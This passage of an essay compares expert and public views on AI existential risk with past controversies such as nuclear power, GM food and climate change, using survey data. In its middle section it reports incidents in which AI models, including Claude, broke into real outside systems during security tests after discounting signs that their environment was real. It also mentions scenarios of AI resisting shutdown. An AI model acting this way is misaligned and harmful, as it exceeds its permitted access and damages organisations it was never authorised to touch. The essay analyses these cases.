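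This rule is the main reason Mayland gave only 2 percent for 2027 but 40 percent for 2030. Many experts with low forecasts also mentioned it. The 10 percent is therefore partly a forecast of what a prize committee will do, and the experts may have rated AI's abilities higher than the figure suggests. The one prize awarded so far came more than seven years after publication, so on a strict reading even 2030 remains uncertain.

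### One outcome tests a small probability only weakly

Even a clear result wouldn't have proved the median expert wrong. If a forecaster judges probabilities well, about one in ten of the events they give a 10 percent chance will happen. A single such event isn't enough to tell whether the forecaster's estimates are generally too low.

The problem is worse for the risk of extinction. Suppose one person puts the chance of a disaster at 5 percent and another at 0.1 percent, and the disaster doesn't happen. The first had given this outcome a 95 percent chance and the second 99.9 percent, so it was only 1.05 times as likely by the second person's estimate. An observer who began with equal confidence in both would now be 51 percent confident in the second, which is almost no change.

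If the disaster happens, the result favours the first person by a factor of 50, but if the disaster is human extinction, nobody will be left to learn from it.

Many forecasts together are a much better test. Suppose the same two people give the same probabilities for 100 unrelated events, and none of them happens. This would have about a 0.6 percent chance of occurring if the first person's estimates were right (0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times), and about a 90 percent chance if the second person's were. The results would therefore favour the second person's estimates by roughly 150 to 1. If five of the events happen instead, the first person's estimates look about right and the second's look far too low.

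Nobody can check forecasts of extinction against results, so researchers check forecasts of AI progress instead. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only AI company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd had also underestimated progress in forecasts made in March 2025.

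Some of the most worried forecasters made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, described AI systems that take over AI research and reach superintelligence within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent, so what the scenario expected in 12 months took about 16.

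These results should change estimates of the danger only modestly. LEAP's experts gave a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Suppose someone accepts both figures and considers only these two scenarios. If they think rapid progress has a 25 percent chance, their overall estimate is 4 percent. If the results persuade them to raise that chance to 50 percent, their estimate rises to 6 percent. A sceptic who thinks that even very capable AI is safe would barely change their estimate.

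Success at predicting AI's abilities may also not extend to predicting political and social developments. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Kokotajlo's earlier essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. The essay's technical predictions largely came true, but most of those about politics, international relations and culture did not. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on how governments and companies respond, which was also one of the main points of disagreement in the adversarial collaboration.

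### Forecasts with a tested theory behind them

Experts can sometimes reach a consensus about the future. In Goldman's example, a layperson can't check an astronomer's calculation of when an eclipse will happen, but can look at the sky on the predicted day. Astronomers have passed this test so often that nobody needs to wait for the next eclipse to believe them. They agree on their predictions because the same theory of motion and gravity has worked in a vast number of earlier cases. Forecasts of global warming also rest partly on physics that scientists have tested in other ways.

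The closest equivalent for AI is the steady trend in what models can do. Nardo says forecasters predicted AI capabilities well because they took such trends seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. But a trend is weaker than a theory, because it doesn't explain why progress should continue or when it might stop. It also covers only capabilities, which are one part of AI risk. Someone can correctly predict that AI will soon do a month of programming without help and still not know whether it will follow instructions.

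To judge future risks from AI, people have to look at how AI systems behave, and by 2026 they could observe some failures outside the laboratory. Anthropic described four of them in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

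These incidents are direct evidence that AI systems can break into real organisations' computers and that they sometimes do harmful things their developers didn't intend. Sceptics could once dismiss both claims as speculation. The incidents are also the kind of real-world demonstration that the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said would matter to them. But that project's crux was about AI that copies itself and avoids shutdown, and a model that pursues an assigned task too recklessly is a different and probably easier problem. People also noticed the break-ins and could respond to them.

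People can already count cases of everyday harms, such as false information and biased decisions, without a forecast. An event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is less certain, but experts think one is more likely than not by 2050, and that forecast can be checked as time passes. For AI to kill or permanently disempower humanity, it would have to become much more capable, pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and overcome people's attempts to stop it. The incidents make the second of these steps somewhat more plausible, but provide little evidence about the third.

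Some creationists make a similar distinction about evolution. They accept that bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, which doctors can observe, but deny that such small changes could have turned fish into land animals. Biologists can point to *Tiktaalik* and many other fossils, which show that the large change took place. People who worry about AI can cite small failures and argue that larger ones will follow, but they have no evidence comparable to the fossils.

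## Do other science controversies fit AI better than evolution?

Several science controversies fit AI better than evolution does, and nuclear power fits best. As with AI, the public worries about it more than experts do, and the same kinds of people tend to worry most about both. The public also worries more than experts about GM food, but the experts mostly agree that it is safe. Climate change fits less well, though its history shows how an issue the political parties once agreed on can come to divide them.

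### Evolution was one of 13 comparisons

Pew Research Center's *Attitudes and Beliefs on Science and Technology Topics* (2015) compares the 2014 answers of AAAS members and US adults on 13 issues. Evolution had only the fifth-widest gap, at 33 points, behind GM food (51), animal research (42), pesticides (40) and climate change (37). The table gives the results, in percent, for evolution and seven issues that involve a possible danger.

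| Answer | AAAS members | US adults | More worried group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living things have evolved | 98 | 65 | Not about a danger |
| GM food is generally safe to eat | 88 | 37 | Public |
| Food grown with pesticides is generally safe to eat | 68 | 28 | Public |
| Favour more nuclear power plants | 65 | 45 | Public |
| Climate change is mostly due to human activity | 87 | 50 | Scientists |
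| World population growth will be a major problem | 82 | 59 | Scientists |
| Favour more offshore oil drilling | 32 | 52 | Scientists |
| Favour more fracking for oil and gas | 31 | 39 | Scientists |

For nuclear power, drilling and fracking, the last column is an inference, because Pew asked only whether people favoured them.

The public was more worried than scientists about three of the seven dangers and less worried about the other four, so either group can be the more worried one. Evolution is an unusual comparison for AI because AI might threaten people's health or jobs, and evolution doesn't.

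### GM food: a worried public without a party divide

In 2014, 57 percent of adults said GM food is generally unsafe to eat. One reason may be that most people didn't think the science was settled. According to Pew Research Center, 67 percent said scientists don't clearly understand the health effects of GM crops. But 66 percent knew that scientists agree on evolution. Many people who distrust GM food therefore probably see themselves as cautious about an open question, while many creationists know they disagree with scientists.

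Party made almost no difference to opinion on GM food. Pew Research Center found that 43 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of Democrats called it safe, a gap that could be due to chance. Men and women were much further apart, at 47 and 28 percent. Opinion on AI looked similar until 2026, with almost no party gap and somewhat more worry among women.

Views of GM food vary with education much more than views of AI do. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 57 percent called GM food safe, compared with 32 percent of those with a high school education or less, while people at every level of education see about the same risk in AI. Postgraduates were no more likely than other people to say that scientists understand the health effects of GM food, so a belief that the science is settled can't explain why more of them called it safe.

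The comparison with GM food fails on expert opinion. Nearly nine in ten scientists disagree with people who think GM food is dangerous, whereas people who see a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment agree with the median AI researcher. Scientists can also test a GM crop by feeding it to animals, but there is no equivalent test for a future superintelligence.

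In a survey published in 2020, Pew asked about GM food again and let people say they didn't know enough to answer. A third of Americans chose that option, about a quarter called GM food safe, and nearly four in ten called it unsafe. The 2014 question did not offer that option, and only 6 percent of people gave no answer. Many of the 57 percent who called GM food unsafe in 2014 may therefore not have held that view firmly.

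### Nuclear power and the psychology of dread

In 2014, 60 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats favoured more nuclear power plants, according to Pew Research Center. Women and younger adults were less supportive than men and older adults, and religion made no difference. Women and young adults are also more worried about AI in most polls, and Democrats became more worried than Republicans in 2026. Postgraduates were more likely than others to favour nuclear power, but there is no similar pattern in how people rate the risk of AI.

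The psychologist Paul Slovic spent decades studying why lay people and specialists disagree about dangers like AI. In *Perception of risk* (1987), he argued that well-intended policies may fail if policymakers don't understand how the public thinks about risk.

In an early study, *Rating the Risks*, Slovic and his colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a community club, and risk experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the rest in proportion, so a rating of 200 meant an item was 20 times as risky. The League members and the students put nuclear power first, ahead of handguns and motor vehicles. The club members put it eighth, and the experts rated it much less risky than the other groups did.

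The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each item kills in a year. Lay people's ratings followed it only moderately, partly because they were thinking about disasters. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year.

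All four groups also rated the 30 items on nine characteristics, such as whether people choose to take the risk and whether they can control it. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. The nine characteristics largely reduced to two factors, which *High impact low probability events*, a recent review, describes as "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Dread covers fear, the potential for catastrophe, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Unknown risks are new, hard to observe, and slow to cause harm. Slovic and his colleagues could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from how much those groups dreaded a hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to kill, and how many deaths they expected in normal and disastrous years. The experts' risk ratings were not related to any of the nine characteristics.

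Dread can be justified. Annual deaths are a poor measure of a danger that is rare but could kill a great many people at once, and people can reasonably care whether a risk is voluntary or threatens future generations.

On this account, AI would frighten people because it is new, most people had no say in its development, and the worst outcome experts discuss is human extinction. Trust and personal benefit also matter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) reports that people fear nuclear power and nuclear waste more than radiation experts do, but fear medical X-rays and natural radon gas less. It attributes such differences partly to trust in the people who manage a technology and partly to its direct benefits. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and only a minority expect AI to benefit them personally.

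Slovic's account fits AI experts less well. His experts could judge nuclear power by counting or calculating deaths. Nobody can do that for extinction caused by AI, so AI experts have to consider how bad the worst case would be and whether people could prevent it. Severin Field's survey found that their disagreement is largely about whether people will be able to control AI. In Slovic's study, control was one of the nine characteristics unrelated to the experts' ratings.

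Risk perceptions also don't always fall into just these two factors. *Public health crisis as a stress test* repeated the analysis for COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. For half of these topics, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor, separate from dread. The same could be true of AI, since most people want more control over its use in their own lives.

### Slovic's method applied to AI

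*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used Slovic's approach to compare 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 of 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs", on how likely they were within ten years, how risky and useful they would be, and whether they would be good or bad overall. The table gives the averages on a scale from −100 to +100.

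| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Personal risk | 19 | 35 |
| Usefulness | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

The public saw more risk and less benefit in AI than experts did, as in the American surveys. Members of the public who thought AI was riskier also tended to think it was less useful, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation among experts was −0.30, so they were more likely to see AI as both dangerous and useful. Experts gave benefits about three times as much weight as risks in their overall judgements, and the public gave them about twice as much.

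In the German results, the public rated most scenarios as less likely than the experts did, but rated "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" as more likely. LEAP's experts thought a smaller AI disaster more likely than its public did, but the German results suggest that the public thinks the worst disasters more likely than experts do.

These results should be treated with caution because the researchers found the experts partly through their own contacts, and about two-thirds of the experts were in Germany. The experts were also younger than the public sample and mostly men. The study does not test Slovic's explanation, because participants did not rate how much they dreaded each scenario or how unfamiliar it seemed. A later study, *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, also uses his method but covers only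 how subjective a task is and how much harm an error would do. Dread and unfamiliarity are a plausible explanation for the gap over AI, but it still needs a direct test.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public opinion in several countries, explicitly compares AI with nuclear power. It notes that people's views on how to regulate nuclear energy have changed a lot in response to prominent events, and suggests that AI is similar. It also finds strong support for regulation that puts safety ahead of innovation.

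American opinion on nuclear power has also become more favourable. By 2025, about six in ten adults told Pew they favoured more plants, including about half of Democrats. Public fear of a technology can therefore fade, but reactors have a decades-long safety record and their design changes slowly. AI systems change every few months, so a good record with today's models is weaker evidence that the next ones will be safe.

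### How climate change became a party issue

Climate change resembles AI in that much of the concern is about larger changes to come, although scientists can already measure the warming that has happened. Experts agree far more about climate change than about AI. In 2014, 87 percent of AAAS members, and 89 percent of the earth scientists among them, said that human activity is the main cause of the warming. AAAS members were also more worried than the public. Pew Research Center found that 77 percent of them called climate change a very serious problem, compared with a third of adults in 2013.

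The public divides mainly by party on climate change. In 2014, 71 percent of Democrats and 27 percent of Republicans said the Earth is warming because of human activity. In Gallup's more recent polls, about six in ten adults say humans are the main cause, and the parties are still roughly 50 points apart.

Republicans and Democrats once held similar views on climate change. George H. W. Bush, a Republican president, signed the first UN climate treaty in 1992, and the Senate approved it with support from both parties. In 1997, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup the effects of global warming had already begun. The Kyoto Protocol, agreed that December, would have required the United States to cut its emissions. Fossil-fuel companies and conservative think tanks campaigned against such limits and questioned the science behind them. Al Gore, the Democratic vice-president,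 became the best-known advocate of action, and George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about four in ten Republicans said the effects had begun.

The share of adults who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 77 percent in 2006 to about six in ten in 2009. New evidence can't explain this drop, since most scientists continued to blame human activity for warming. In a 2012 paper, the sociologist Robert Brulle and two colleagues found that public concern about climate change followed politicians' statements and the state of the economy much more than the weather or new science.

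The table compares the steps with what has happened so far for AI.

| Step | Climate change | AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties' voters hold similar views | 1997: about half of each said warming had begun | 2023: 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans said AI could threaten human existence |
| A costly policy comes under discussion | Limits on emissions | A slowdown in AI development |
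| Industry funds opposition | Fossil-fuel companies | An AI investor and an AI company's president |
| Party leaders take opposite sides | Gore and George W. Bush | President Trump resists a slowdown, but voters don't clearly link either party with the issue |
| Voters follow | A gap of about 34 points by 2008 | Gaps of about 25 points in two polls in September |

The first three steps have clearly happened for AI, the fifth seems to have begun, and the fourth is the least complete. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats.

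Politicians have plenty of freedom to choose a side while AI remains a low priority for voters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) points out that political leaders and lobbyists have the most influence over policy when few voters pay attention.

So far, Americans disagree more about whether to slow AI down than about whether it is dangerous. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split over whether it is acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. On climate change, by contrast, many opponents of limits on emissions came to deny the problem. Republicans could also come to deny the risks of AI, and the new party gap over how serious those risks are may be an early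 sign.

Climate change itself could also divide opinion on AI along party lines. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that 53 percent of adults were highly concerned about AI's environmental impact in 2026, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase. Worries about local data centres are less partisan, as the headline suggests.

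### Scoring the comparisons

The table scores each controversy by how closely it resembles the debate over existential risk from AI. A close match on a feature scores 1, a partial match ½ and a mismatch 0.

| Subject | Expert agreement | More worried group | Main divisions among the public | Time of the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Divided | Public, on most questions | Age, sex and, since 2026, party | Present signs and a forecast | – |
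| Nuclear power | 65 percent favour it (½) | Public (1) | Party, sex and age (1) | Present record and rare future accidents (½) | 3 |
| GM food | 88 percent call it safe (0) | Public (1) | Sex and education (½) | Present (½) | 2 |
| Climate change | 87 percent blame humans (0) | Scientists (0) | Party and age (½) | Present trend and a forecast (1) | 1½ |
| Evolution | 98 percent accept it (0) | Not about a danger (0) | Religion, party and education (½) | Past (0) | ½ |

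These scores are judgement calls, but nuclear power would still come first if any one of them changed by half a point. Nuclear power gets only half a point for expert agreement because Pew asked AAAS members about policy, and a member could think reactors are safe but still oppose new ones because of their cost. Radiation specialists mostly agree that the danger is lower than the public thinks.

The ranking applies only to existential risk. On everyday harms such as false information, experts and the public are about equally worried, and none of these controversies is a good match.
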